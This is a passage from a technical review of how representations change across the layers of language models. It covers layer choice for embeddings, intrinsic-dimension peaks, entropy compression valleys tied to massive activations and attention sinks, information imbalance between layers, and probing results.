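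Two further examples are weaker evidence. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) takes its embeddings from layer 10 of Evo, a model trained on DNA. Its reasons include the favourable geometry of layers 9 and 10, but also earlier findings about middle layers in other models, so the choice is only partly independent evidence. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) used Mistral-7B to encode the prompts for an image generator. Layer 15 worked better than the input layer and the last two layers, but the study compared only these four. The last layer of T5, an encoder-decoder model, beat all of them.

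### The training-objective explanation

The usual explanation is that a language model's late layers specialise in predicting the next token. If a review ends with "I would not recommend this", the likely next tokens, such as "film" or a full stop, reveal little about whether the review is favourable. A vector that mainly encodes those tokens is therefore poor for sorting reviews by sentiment.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested each layer for both prediction and embedding. For prediction, it applied the model's unembedding to each layer's vectors (the logit lens). Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, fell from above 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. Probes trained on the same models did best at 25% to 75% of the depth, where they outperformed probes on early and late layers by 10% to 20%. On ARC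 Easy, a set of school science questions, answers read through the unembedding improved mainly in the second half of the network, while the probes peaked earlier.

These results fit the explanation, but they do not show that late layers discard information about the text. A linear probe also does worse if the information is still there in a form that a linear classifier cannot easily use. The logit lens is also biased, because the unembedding was trained on the last layer's vectors and may decode earlier ones incorrectly.

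Prompts provide another test of this explanation. Researchers can place a text in the template *This sentence: "[TEXT]" means in one word:* and keep the last token's vector. The likely next token is then a summary of the text, so a vector that predicts it well should also be a good embedding. *ReverseEOL* (2026) used such prompts with Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2 models of about 7 billion parameters. The last layer was still not the best, but the layer just before it was the best or very close to it. Making the next token a summary thus removed most of the late decline, as the explanation predicts.

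### Models trained to embed with their last layer

If next-token prediction makes the last layer a poor source of embeddings, training a model to use that layer's output as its embedding should remove the disadvantage. Embedding models are trained this way, usually with a contrastive objective, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart.

Zhang, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think*, compare the generative model Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct with Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which has the same design and started from its weights, but was then trained to embed images and text. They matched queries to documents using the token vectors from each model's last layer. The embedding model ranked the right result first in 61.2% of image searches, compared with 15.6% for the generative model. The additional training must account for the difference.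 They did not test the generative model's earlier layers, so the comparison does not show which of its layers gives the best embeddings.

The same paper contains a layer sweep that is easy to misread. Its search score adds two terms:

$$s_\ell(q,c) = z^{L}_q \cdot z^{L}_c + \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i}\max_{j}\; h^{\ell}_{q,i}\cdot h^{\ell}_{c,j}$$

The first term compares the pooled vectors of the query $q$ and the candidate $c$. The second, called late interaction, matches each of the query's $|q|$ tokens to the most similar candidate token and averages the similarities. All vectors have length 1. The main sweep varies only $\ell$, the layer that supplies the late-interaction tokens. The pooled vectors always come from the last layer.

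On ten document-search tasks, jina-embeddings-v4 did best when the tokens came from its final layer, with a score of 89.40. Its best earlier layer scored 86.88. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B varied by less than 0.8 points from layer 4 to layer 28 on a set of 24 tasks. In a second sweep, Zhang and colleagues took the pooled vectors and the tokens from the same layer:

| Layer of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | Only the tokens come from this layer | Tokens and pooled vectors both come from this layer |
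|---|---|---|
| 4 | 79.42 | 48.59 |
| 8 | 79.83 | 62.28 |
| 12 | 79.67 | 64.77 |
| 16 | 79.70 | 60.71 |
| 20 | 80.16 | 72.34 |
| 24 | 80.04 | 76.29 |
| 28 (last) | 80.10 | 80.10 |

The last layer's pooled vectors score 79.27 on their own, so late interaction adds between 0.15 and 0.89 points, whichever layer it uses. The middle column is flat mainly because the pooled term stays fixed, not because layer 4 gives embeddings almost as good as those of layer 28. When both parts of the score come from the same layer, quality rises by more than 30 points from layer 4 to layer 28 and is highest at the end, as the training-objective explanation predicts.

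Other embedding models fit this explanation less well. LLM2Vec was also trained for embeddings, but its last layer was not the best on any task in Skean and colleagues' table. The contrastive encoders in *Reading Between the Layers* performed best at the final layer with CLS or last-token pooling, but at an early layer with mean pooling. Training for embeddings therefore often improves the last layer, but does not make it the best one for every pooling method. BERT's intermediate layers also beat its last one, even though it was trained to fill in masked words rather than predict the next word. The explanation therefore has to cover token prediction more generally, and even then it accounts for only part of the pattern.

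### How much of the gain comes from picking the winner

Test scores contain random error, so the highest of many scores tends to be too high. Suppose a network has 32 equally good layers, and each layer's measured accuracy has an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, which is about right for 2,000 test examples at 70% accuracy. The highest of the 32 scores would then exceed the last layer's by about 2.1 points on average. In practice the inflation is smaller, because researchers test all the layers on the same examples and neighbouring layers tend to make the same mistakes. It would also be smaller if they chose one layer for all tasks instead of a new one for each.

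Counting the tasks on which an earlier layer wins is even less informative. If all 24 layers of Pythia 410M were equally good, an earlier layer would beat the last on about 96% of tasks, which is close to the reported 96.6%. By contrast, the last layer of the encoders in *Reading Between the Layers* was the best in 23.5% of comparisons, while chance would give about 8% in a 12-layer network, the most common depth among them. The last layer of these encoders is therefore better than a typical layer, even though some other layer usually beats it.

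The remedy is to choose the layer without looking at the test scores. *Layer by Layer* does not describe such a step, but several later studies include one. *Contrastive Prompting Enhances Sentence Embeddings in LLMs through Inference-Time Steering* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recommends picking the layer using separate validation data. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* combines layers selected using a sample of the training data.

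*Reading Between the Layers* selects a layer without labels. Its index combines several measures of a layer's geometry, including the TwoNN estimate, and mildly favors layers about four-fifths of the way through the model. The chosen layer beat the last layer by 1.20 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.54). That is 40% of the 3.00-point oracle gain, so at least that share of the advantage is probably real. However, the researchers also used these benchmarks to support the design of their index.

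No single geometric measure worked nearly as well. Choosing a layer by intrinsic dimension, entropy or any of the other measures alone gave one of the three best layers in at most 42.8% of comparisons, while always choosing the last layer did so in 38.9%. In these encoders, a layer's dimension alone is therefore a poor guide to its embedding quality.

For language models, Odonnat and colleagues tested a fixed rule of taking the output of the second normalisation step at 60% of the network's depth, which recovered 86% of the oracle gain on average. The test is not fully independent because they derived the rule from their own results. However, using one location for all models and datasets reduces the influence of chance much more than choosing a new location each time. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain most of the advantage in their language models.

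### Pooling and normalisation

The method of reading out a vector can matter more than the layer it comes from. Cheng, Wang and colleagues compiled figures in which Llama 2 7B averaged 47.06 on seven STS datasets with mean pooling and 70.03 with the one-word prompt and last-token pooling. The two results may not come from the same layer, but the 23-point difference is larger than any gain from choosing a layer in the studies above.

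Pooling should hurt the last layer most. In a causal model, each token's final vector is used to predict the next token. Averaging these vectors mixes many predictions, most of them about words already in the text, while last-token pooling keeps only one prediction, which may be a comma. Middle-layer vectors are less specialized for predicting the next token, so pooling should hurt them less. The last layer can therefore score low because the pooling method doesn't suit it.

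The extra normalisation step after the last layer causes a similar problem, because common software applies it to that layer's output but not to the others. Consider the vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.9999, because the first number is much larger than the others. If the model's learned scaling divides the first number by 100, the vectors become (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), with a similarity of 0.5. Scores based on cosine similarity can therefore change a great deal at the end of the network even if the last layer does nothing unusual. Odonnat and colleagues' rule compares a normalised vector at 60% depth with an unnormalised one at the end, so some of its advantage may come from the normalisation and not from the depth.

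Embeddings can also score well on these tasks because of features that have little to do with understanding a text. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, gave each token a random vector, averaged the vectors over each sentence and applied simple corrections. On STS, these embeddings scored nearly as well as BERT's. Random vectors contain no information about meaning, so they can score well only because similar sentences tend to share words. An early layer that still mainly encodes which words are present could do well for the same reason.

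### Why a peak in quality is not a phase

Like the ID peak, a real peak in quality is compatible with gradual refinement. Suppose that useful information about the context builds up at a steady rate, while preparation for the next token increasingly interferes with it. With $t$ as the fraction of the network already passed, quality might follow

$$Q(t) = t - 0.8\,t^2$$

This curve rises smoothly to a maximum of 0.31 at $t = 0.625$ (layer 20 of 32), then declines to 0.20 at the last layer. A researcher who scored every layer would find that an intermediate layer does much better than the last one, although both trends are gradual.

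The position of the peak adds little evidence for processing phases. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* treats the best probe scores as aligned with a middle phase of compression, but the range it gives, 25% to 75% of the depth, is so wide that a peak placed at random would fall there half the time.

The best layer depends on the task and the pooling method, and averaging over 32 tasks would hide a sharp change in any one task. The evidence for a distinct run of embedding layers would be stronger if many tasks improved and declined at the same layers.

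The valley in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* comes closer. A single trade-off between growing information and growing interference would produce one hump, so it doesn't explain a fall followed by a recovery. The fall appeared on several kinds of task in every model tested, and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B shows a similar dip at layer 16 when all its vectors come from one layer. But the tasks all use the same vectors, so their results are not independent evidence. If a few very large numbers dominated those vectors at mid-depth, as in the cosine example above, scores on many tasks could fall together without any loss of information about the text.

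## Why some measures show expansion and others compression at mid-depth

Studies of similar models report opposite changes in the middle layers. Across many texts, estimated ID peaks there. Among the tokens of a single text, *Layer by Layer* reports a *compression valley*, in which matrix-based entropy dips at mid-depth and then recovers. This entropy is low when most of a cloud's spread lies along a few directions. The difference in point clouds explains only part of the conflict, because ID also peaks among the tokens of a single text. The valley depends on matrix-based entropy, which one very long vector can dominate, and many language models produce such a vector at the first token.

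### Entropy and curvature in Pythia, Mamba and BERT

*Layer by Layer* compares the entropy of each text's tokens in Pythia-410M, Mamba-370M and BERT-base, using passages from WikiText-103. Pythia's entropy drops strongly at mid-depth, while BERT's stays high throughout. Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's, and the researchers place its compression between the other two. Among Pythia models of 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the drop is deeper in larger models. In Pythia-410M, it deepens steadily during training, while the earliest layers change little after the initial steps.

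The researchers also measured *curvature*, which treats a text as a path from each token's vector to the next and averages the angle at which the path turns. For a text of $T$ tokens with vectors $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and steps $v_k = z_{k+1} - z_k$, it is

$$\bar C = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{k=1}^{T-2}\arccos\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}$$

A straight path has a curvature of 0°. If the token vectors were unrelated and equally long, the curvature would be about 120°, because each step away from a token partly undoes the step toward it. Curvature fell in Pythia's middle layers during training and was lower in larger models. BERT's curves were again the most stable of the three.

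The researchers conclude that autoregressive training causes the valley. They also found a valley in AIM, an autoregressive image model, which suggests that the cause is not specific to text.

The training objective alone cannot explain why Pythia's valley is much deeper than Mamba's, because both models learn to predict the next token. BERT differs from Pythia in its attention as well as its objective, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Among versions of Llama 3 trained further with LLM2Vec, one with two-way attention and unsupervised training had higher token entropy than the original, but one with an additional supervised stage had lower entropy.

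A measurement inside the layers gives a better clue to the cause. The outputs of the attention and MLP blocks showed only mild compression, and the marked drop in entropy appeared after the model added them to the residual stream. The researchers compare this to a filter that removes noise. But the residual stream is a running sum, so something a single early layer added can also keep its entropy low.

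### Dimension among the tokens of one text

Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, applied nearest-neighbour estimators to the token clouds of individual texts, where the valley appears. They took the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 texts from the Pile and estimated the dimension of each text's cloud at every layer of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. They mainly used GRIDE with the second and fourth neighbours.

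The estimated dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and two other estimators gave similar curves. In OPT, the peak for one sample text came at about layer 20, close to where Cheng and colleagues found it across texts. Together with the earlier results, this fills in all four combinations of cloud and measure:

| Cloud | Nearest-neighbour ID | Matrix-based entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One vector per text | peak (Cheng and colleagues) | peak (Schulte and Rügamer) |
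| All tokens of one text | peak (Viswanathan and colleagues) | valley (*Layer by Layer*) |

The valley appears in only one of the four combinations, the entropy measure applied to the token cloud, so neither the measure nor the cloud produces it alone.

The two ID peaks may still have different causes, because shuffling affects them in opposite ways. Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled each text in smaller and smaller blocks until every token was in a random position. The more thoroughly they shuffled a text, the higher its ID peak became. When ID is measured across texts, shuffling lowers the peak, and they reproduced that result in Llama with last-token representations from the same 2,244 texts.

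Their explanations for the two effects are hard to reconcile. They attribute the lower dimension of ordinary prose within a text to the meaning its tokens share, but the lower dimension of shuffled sequences across texts to the last tokens sharing less meaning.

The relation between ID and surprisal also reverses. In OPT, texts whose tokens had a higher ID were harder to predict, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite tendency, but they compared combinations of model and corpus, not individual texts within one model. A high ID among tokens therefore cannot be interpreted in the same way as a high ID among texts.

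Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* that ID itself falls in the middle layers. Their main model, Qwen3, solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and they computed a maximum-likelihood estimate of ID using the last-position vector at each generation step as one point. They interpret the drop as a sign that the middle layers turn information about particular tokens into more compact, abstract rules.

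This interpretation is uncertain because the sample came from only 50 problems, with at most 30 generated tokens each. The estimator used 20 neighbours. If the vectors from one problem lie close together, 20 neighbours take up most of that problem's cluster, and the estimate comes out too low. This error would produce a dip if the clusters were tightest in the middle layers, which remains untested. The problems are also much alike, and Joshi and colleagues found a similar trough on simple arithmetic. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) avoids mixing problems by measuring each prompt's generated tokens as a separate cloud, with up to 15,000 tokens per prompt.

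### Anisotropy by layer

*Anisotropy* is the share of a cloud's total spread that lies along its single strongest direction. It is the largest of the shares used to calculate matrix-based entropy, so entropy must be low when anisotropy is close to 1.

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, measured anisotropy in batches of at least 4,096 token vectors from Wikipedia text. In causal models, including GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon, it followed a bell-shaped curve that peaked in the middle layers. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa had flatter curves. The peak in causal models shows the same compression as the compression valley, but in token clouds much larger than a single short text.

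Two arrangements of vectors can produce high anisotropy. One is a shared drift that moves the whole cloud of vectors away from the origin. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) describes earlier work in which subtracting the average vector removed nearly all the anisotropy, as one would expect if a shared drift had caused it. The other is a small number of extremely long vectors, which subtracting the average does little to correct. If one vector in a batch of 4,096 is far longer than the rest, subtracting the average removes only 1/4,096 of the spread that vector causes.

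Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the average before computing their scores and still found the bell-shaped curve, so a shared drift cannot be the whole cause.

They also used TwoNN to track the ID of pooled tokens during training. Averaged over all layers, it rose sharply and later declined, whereas Cheng and colleagues saw the ID of last-token representations grow at every layer. When we describe expansion and compression over training, we therefore also need to specify which point cloud we mean.

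### Massive activations and attention sinks

The long vectors come from *massive activations*, a handful of entries up to 100,000 times larger than the others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) identified them in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In Llama 2 7B, they occur at two fixed positions in the vector, and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their values barely change with the text, and Sun and colleagues conclude that they act as *biases*, constants that a model adds regardless of its input.

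Massive activations often occur with *attention sinks*, tokens that carry little meaning but receive much of the attention from attention heads. (Heads are the parallel units of an attention block, each with its own pattern of attention.) The sink is usually the first token. One explanation is that a head must put all of its attention somewhere, even when there is nothing useful to copy. The first token adds almost nothing to the head's output, so attending to it leaves the other tokens' vectors almost unchanged.

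Enrique Queipo-de-Llano, Álvaro Arroyo and colleagues connected both phenomena to the valley in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. They proved that one sufficiently long vector must lower the entropy. Let $c$ be the squared length of the first token's vector divided by the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The total spread is the sum of all the squared lengths, and the first token's own direction contains at least its squared length. The share along the strongest direction, $p_1$, therefore satisfies

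$$p_1 \ge \frac{c}{c+1}$$

For example, if a text has 1,000 tokens whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the entropy is $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, and the effective rank is 1,000. If the first vector becomes 1,000 times longer and the other 999 don't change, the ratio $c$ becomes about 1,000, so the first direction holds 99.9% of the spread. The entropy falls to about 0.015 and the effective rank to about 1.01.

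This change barely affects nearest-neighbour ID. The long vector is too far away to be a near neighbour of any other token, so it affects only its own distance ratio, one of about a thousand. Its neighbours are all nearly the same distance from it, so the logarithm of that ratio is close to zero, which raises a TwoNN estimate by about 0.1%. The same tokens can therefore show a peak in ID and a valley in entropy. Last-token clouds don't have this problem because they leave out the first token.

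Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this account on six models, with 7,500 GSM8K problems as input. The first token's vector suddenly grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically within the first five or so layers. At the same point, entropy fell and attention sinks appeared. Layer-to-layer changes in the vector's length correlated with changes in entropy at −0.9 on average. In the compressed layers of Pythia-410M, the theorem's upper limit on entropy nearly matched the measured values, so the first token accounted for almost all of the drop in entropy.

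They then stopped the growth by deleting an MLP block's update to the first token and leaving its updates to all other tokens in place. In Llama 3 8B, deleting this update in the first layer was enough:

| | Normal model | First MLP update to the first token deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest entropy | 0.02 bits | 0.4 to 0.5 bits |
| Share of heads with a sink | 0.85 to 1.0 | 0 |
| First token's length compared with other tokens | about 100 times | at most 2 times |

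Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B build up the long vector in more than one stage. Deleting one stage weakened the compression, and deleting all of them removed it.

These experiments establish the cause of the valley in the models tested. They also explain why the entropy drop appears in the residual stream but hardly at all in the blocks' outputs. An early MLP block adds the long vector to the residual stream, where it stays as later blocks add their own outputs. The experiments do not cover Mamba, which has no attention heads, or the image model AIM.

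The link between massive activations and attention sinks is less secure. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention models in which sinks remained after the valley had gone. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changes to a model's design and training can suppress either massive activations or sinks without suppressing the other, and attributes their usual co-occurrence to incidental features of the architecture. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes an experiment in which weakening part of the training signal to attention suppressed massive activations while the sinks persisted. A single cause therefore does not necessarily produce both the valley and the sinks.

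### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use the first token's vector to divide the network into three phases:

| Phase | Share of depth | First token's vector | Typical attention pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | 0–20% | similar in length to the others | spread over many tokens |
| Compression | 20–85% | far longer than the others | concentrated on the first token |
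| Refinement | 85–100% | closer in length to the others | concentrated on the current or previous token |

In the mixing phase, tokens gather information from the rest of the text. The first token's long vector then appears, and attention sinks limit further exchange. The researchers think this keeps the tokens' vectors from becoming too alike. In the last phase, the other tokens' vectors grow until the first token's vector is less than ten times as long, and the entropy recovers. Attention becomes narrowly focused, mostly in models that use rotary position encoding, a common way of telling a model the order of its tokens. Bloom, which does not use it, returned to broad mixing.

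Attention provides evidence for these phases that does not depend on entropy. The researchers scored how widely each token's attention was spread, and the score dropped from 0.70–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. This drop bears on the shared-work claim because it shows a change in what the layers do, which the valley alone does not show.

The percentages are approximate, and in some models the mixing phase lasts a single layer. Gemma 7B reaches the same imbalance differently, because its first token has a long vector from the start and the early layers shorten the others. Predictions begin to improve markedly around mid-depth, in the middle of the compression phase, but the researchers do not count this as a phase boundary because the massive activations neither appear nor disappear there. They define phases by the length of one token's vector, so another kind of change could give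 different boundaries.

### Whether the valley reflects the other tokens

By the researchers' own theorem, the dominant direction in the compressed layers is the first token's. In a causal model, the first token can attend only to itself, so if every text starts with the same special token, that token's vector at a given layer is identical for every text. The direction that holds nearly all the spread therefore contains no information about what the text says. This undermines the researchers' description of the compressed layers as keeping a few dominant directions that hold high-level context and discarding redundant information.

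To find out whether the other tokens become compressed, a researcher would have to leave the first token out of the cloud and recompute the entropy. Some existing measurements come close to this:

- **Nearest-neighbour ID**, which one distant vector barely affects, peaks among a text's tokens. This is evidence against a general collapse at the scale of near neighbours.
- **Curvature** is also insensitive to the first token, which affects only one of the angles in the average. Its decline in Pythia's middle layers during training therefore suggests a real change in how the other tokens are arranged, but a smoother path need not have fewer dimensions.
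- **Similarity to the first token** tends to rise after the sink appears, as *OrthoRank* (2025) found by comparing token vectors after normalisation. The first token's own direction stays nearly constant, so the other tokens must be turning toward it. They do this progressively over many layers.

Attention sinks could affect the other tokens more directly, because a head that attends mostly to the first token copies little from anywhere else. But they don't stop the exchange of information entirely. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink when the first token receives at least 30% of its attention on average, which can leave up to 70% for other tokens. The number of middle-layer heads that have a sink also varies with the text.

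The valley looks more like a by-product of a common design than a stage that language processing requires. Sun and colleagues found massive activations indispensable in models that already had them, but *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* recounts that they do not form if designers give attention its own adjustable biases. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that suppressing them need not reduce performance. In *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), a standard model's normalised entropy falls almost to zero in the middle layers, while a model whose layers differ in width avoids this collapse.

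Its relation to embedding quality is also unclear. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that compression helps with tasks such as classification by discarding irrelevant detail, and they point out that scores peak within the compression phase. They did not report whether the scores fell when they removed the long vector, which would be the direct test. Two other studies disagree with them about where the best layers lie:

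- In Evo, the DNA model, *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* places the best layer just before the compression. Effective rank is highest at layers 9 and 10 and drops at layer 11, where the first token's vector also grows.
- *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* finds weak performance on tests of meaning at 40–60% of the depth, where entropy is lowest or just beginning to recover. In those layers, the representations depend most strongly on which words the text contains.

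Mean pooling could cause such a dip if the average includes the first token. In a text of 100 tokens, if the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 1, the first adds a component of length 10 to the average, while the other 99 together add a component of length at most 1. All texts would then get nearly the same vector.

### How abruptly the valley begins

The entropy valley begins much more abruptly than the ID peak. In Llama 3 8B, a single update by one MLP block to one token accounts for nearly the whole drop in entropy, while the model's broad ID peak is compatible with an almost even rise over many layers. The valley also begins at the same layer for every text, so averaging over texts does not blur its start. In Pythia-410M, for example, the main transition always comes at layer 5.

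Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, explain how one block can have such a large effect. They found that a single entry in the input vector of a particular MLP block controls whether massive activations appear. When that entry is large enough (or small enough, in some models), a few columns of the block's weight matrix dominate its output, and these columns contain the pattern of the massive activation.

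Several measures also change together at this point, as they should if the boundary is sharp, but they are not all independent. The theorem links entropy to the length of the first token's vector, and the spread of attention must narrow when one token receives most of it. That leaves two separate changes, in vector length and attention, and models can have one without the other. The end of the valley is less sharp, since the other tokens' vectors begin to grow at 40–60% of the depth, long before the refinement phase is supposed to start.

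The valley's sharp onset also does not coincide with either edge of the ID peak. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector grows in the first layer, whereas the ID peak runs from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20. Most of the rise in the dimension of the last-token representations, and the start of its fall, therefore occur within what the three-phase account treats as a single phase of compression. The sharp onset is still evidence of a sudden change in how the model handles its first token.

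## What information the layers hold before, during and after the dimension peak

The ID profile describes the shape of a cloud of representations, and clouds of the same shape can encode different information. To argue that the layers around the peak perform a distinct kind of processing, researchers have to show that the content of the representations also changes at about that depth. Cheng and colleagues tested this by comparing which texts lie close together at different layers and by training probes on each layer.

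### Information imbalance

Suppose two texts are nearest neighbours at layer 5 of a model. If they are also close together at layer 12, and the same goes for most other pairs, the two layers arrange the texts in much the same way. *Information imbalance* measures how far this holds. A researcher takes each text $i$ in turn and ranks all the others by their distance from it, once in representation $A$ and once in representation $B$. If $r^A_{ij}$ is the rank of text $j$ in $A$, the imbalance for $N$ texts is

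$$\Delta(A\to B)=\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j\,:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}$$

For each text, the sum includes the rank in $B$ of that text's nearest neighbour in $A$. If every nearest neighbour stays the same, each rank is 1 and the imbalance is $2/N$, which is practically 0. If the neighbours in $A$ are unrelated to those in $B$, the average rank is about $N/2$ and the imbalance is about 1. With 10,000 texts, an imbalance of 0.1 means an average rank of 500. That would happen, for example, if 90% of the texts kept their nearest neighbour and the other 10% got a random one.

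The measure depends on direction, as Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) illustrate with the curve $y = x^2$ in *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*. Points with similar $x$ also have similar $y$, but points with similar $y$ may have very different $x$, such as 3 and −3. The imbalance from $x$ to $y$ is therefore lower than the imbalance from $y$ to $x$.

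Only ranks matter, so expanding the whole cloud uniformly has no effect, which is useful because distances between representations tend to grow with depth. But the choice of measure did affect the results. Cheng and colleagues also tried three other ways of comparing layers, including the neighbourhood overlap that Valeriani and colleagues used on proteins and images. Of the three, only linear CKA gave results they could interpret, and those broadly agreed with information imbalance.

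### Which texts are neighbours at the peak

Cheng and colleagues began by comparing every layer with the first. In four of their five models, the imbalance from a layer to the first layer peaked around the ID peak; the pattern was less clear in OLMo. Texts that are neighbours in the high-dimensional layers are therefore often far apart in the first layer. The researchers conclude that the high-dimensional layers "no longer contain the information encoded in the initial representation of the sequence".

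The measurement does not fully support this conclusion. Distances between representations depend mostly on the directions with the most variation, so if a few layers add large new differences between texts, the nearest neighbours change even if all the old differences remain. The initial last-token representation also holds little beyond the identity of the last token and perhaps some nearby words, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rest of the text.

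In the second comparison, Cheng and colleagues counted how many consecutive later layers each layer predicted with an imbalance of at most 0.1. This count dipped at the ID peak. They take the dip to mean that the high-dimensional layers process similar information, and that later layers process different information.

Two patterns could produce such a dip. If layers 7 to 20 formed a block with nearly the same neighbours throughout, layer 7 would predict 13 later layers, layer 8 would predict 12, and so on down to none at layer 20, before the count jumped back up at layer 21. If the representations instead changed faster around the peak, the count would fall and rise smoothly. Only the first pattern would support the shared-work claim, but the paper's description of a dip fits both.

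The strongest geometric result came from comparing different models. Cheng and colleagues ran the same texts through pairs of models and computed the imbalance between every layer of one and every layer of the other. Values below 0.1 were always concentrated among pairs of layers from the two models' ID peaks. OPT makes this result more convincing because its peak comes so late. Its peak layers resemble much earlier layers in the other models, so the similarity follows the peak and not just the depth.

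The peak layers of Pythia and OPT, the two models with the highest ID, predicted neighbours in other models better than those models predicted theirs. Information imbalance between Pythia and OPT was very low in both directions, meaning that each predicted the other's neighbours well. Low values also appeared outside the peaks, however, and the researchers suggest that a high ID may be sufficient but not necessary for similarity between models.

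Acevedo and colleagues compared how DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and Llama-3-8B represent the same text. The two models agreed closely in the very first layers, where the imbalance between them was very small, plausibly because both encode the words of the text with similar embeddings. The imbalance rose briefly at about 10% of the depth and was lowest in the layers from there to about the middle.

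A sentence and its translation express the same meaning in different words. Acevedo and colleagues took 1,000 to 3,000 sentences from novels in English and in each of six other languages. They processed each sentence and its translation separately, then compared the two sets of representations at the same layer of DeepSeek-V3. The imbalance was lowest in the central layers for all six languages, including Hungarian, which is not related to English. When they paired sentences with the wrong translations, the imbalance was 1 at every layer. Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters gave similarly shaped curves. Central layers therefore arrange texts partly by meaning. The study did not measure ID, so it cannot show whether this arrangement begins or ends with the ID peak.

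### What probes can read at each layer

Cheng and colleagues trained probes on five tasks from a standard collection. Each probe was a neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units.

| Task | What the probe has to tell | Accuracy across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence Length | which of five length ranges the sentence falls in | drops sharply from the start of the peak or just before |
| Word Content | which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | drops after the first few layers, partly recovers after the peak |
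| Bigram Shift | whether two adjacent words have changed places | reaches a plateau within the peak |
| Coordination Inversion | whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order | reaches a plateau within the peak |
| Odd Man Out | whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | reaches a plateau within the peak |

The probes performed at chance in every layer when the labels were randomly reassigned, so they were not simply memorising the training examples. Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Accuracy on the last three tasks usually stayed close to its maximum after the ID peak. In OLMo, accuracy sometimes had a late peak near the second rise in ID.

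They also used simpler linear classifiers on two practical tasks, telling positive from negative film reviews and recognising toxic comments. In all five models, accuracy levelled off within the ID peak and remained high. They had located the ID peaks using general text, so the peaks carried over to data not used to find them.

In most of these models, the peak covers 14 or 15 of the 32 layers, so a plateau that began at a random depth would fall inside it almost half the time. A plateau inside the peak is therefore only weak evidence that dimension and content change together. OPT again provides a more informative test because its peak covers only seven layers. Its accuracy on Sentence Length stayed fairly stable until the late peak began, and it reached its plateaus on the other tasks later than the other models did. This is what one would expect if dimension and content were linked, but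 one model is not enough to establish the link.

A plateau in probe accuracy also does not locate a boundary between processing phases. Suppose every layer performs the same refinement, closing 18% of the remaining gap between a probe's accuracy and its ceiling. By layer 15, the probe has covered 95% of the distance from its starting accuracy to the ceiling, so its accuracy levels off in the middle of a dimension peak that runs from layer 7 to layer 20.

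Cheng and colleagues also left out five of the collection's ten tasks. They dropped two because the results were hard to interpret. The other three involve identifying a sentence's tense, whether its subject is singular, and whether its object is singular. Probes did almost perfectly on these across the layers, and the researchers suspect that the models could exploit accidental patterns in the data. If that suspicion is wrong, some grammatical information is readable well before the peak.

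In a replication on six models, Baroni and colleagues confirmed that accuracy on the three remaining tasks tends to be highest within the dimension peak, but they describe the results as "somewhat noisy".

**A probe can succeed by reading a pattern that no later layer uses.** Ananth Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2025 that syntax probes fail to explain how well models do on targeted tests of syntax. A drop in probe accuracy also may not mean that the information is gone. Cheng and colleagues write that the models discard superficial information during the high-dimensional layers, but the partial recovery of accuracy on Word Content is a reason for caution. Either the words were still in the last token's vector in a less accessible form, or attention copied them back from earlier tokens.

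In 2019, Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick reported that probes could read syntax from earlier layers of BERT than they could semantics, roughly matching the order of steps in older language-processing software. By 2023, however, Valeriani and colleagues could cite contrasting results on where semantic information lies. Baroni and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models needed more layers to judge the grammar of more complex sentences, so the apparent order may depend partly on how difficult the test sentences are. In the newer models that Cheng and colleagues tested, performance on the syntactic task and both semantic tasks levels off within the same broad dimension peak.

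### Whether meaning is clearest at the peak or after it

Valeriani and colleagues instead found that, for proteins and images, semantic content is expressed most clearly after the first peak, where the intrinsic dimension is low. They measured this by the share of a point's nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point.

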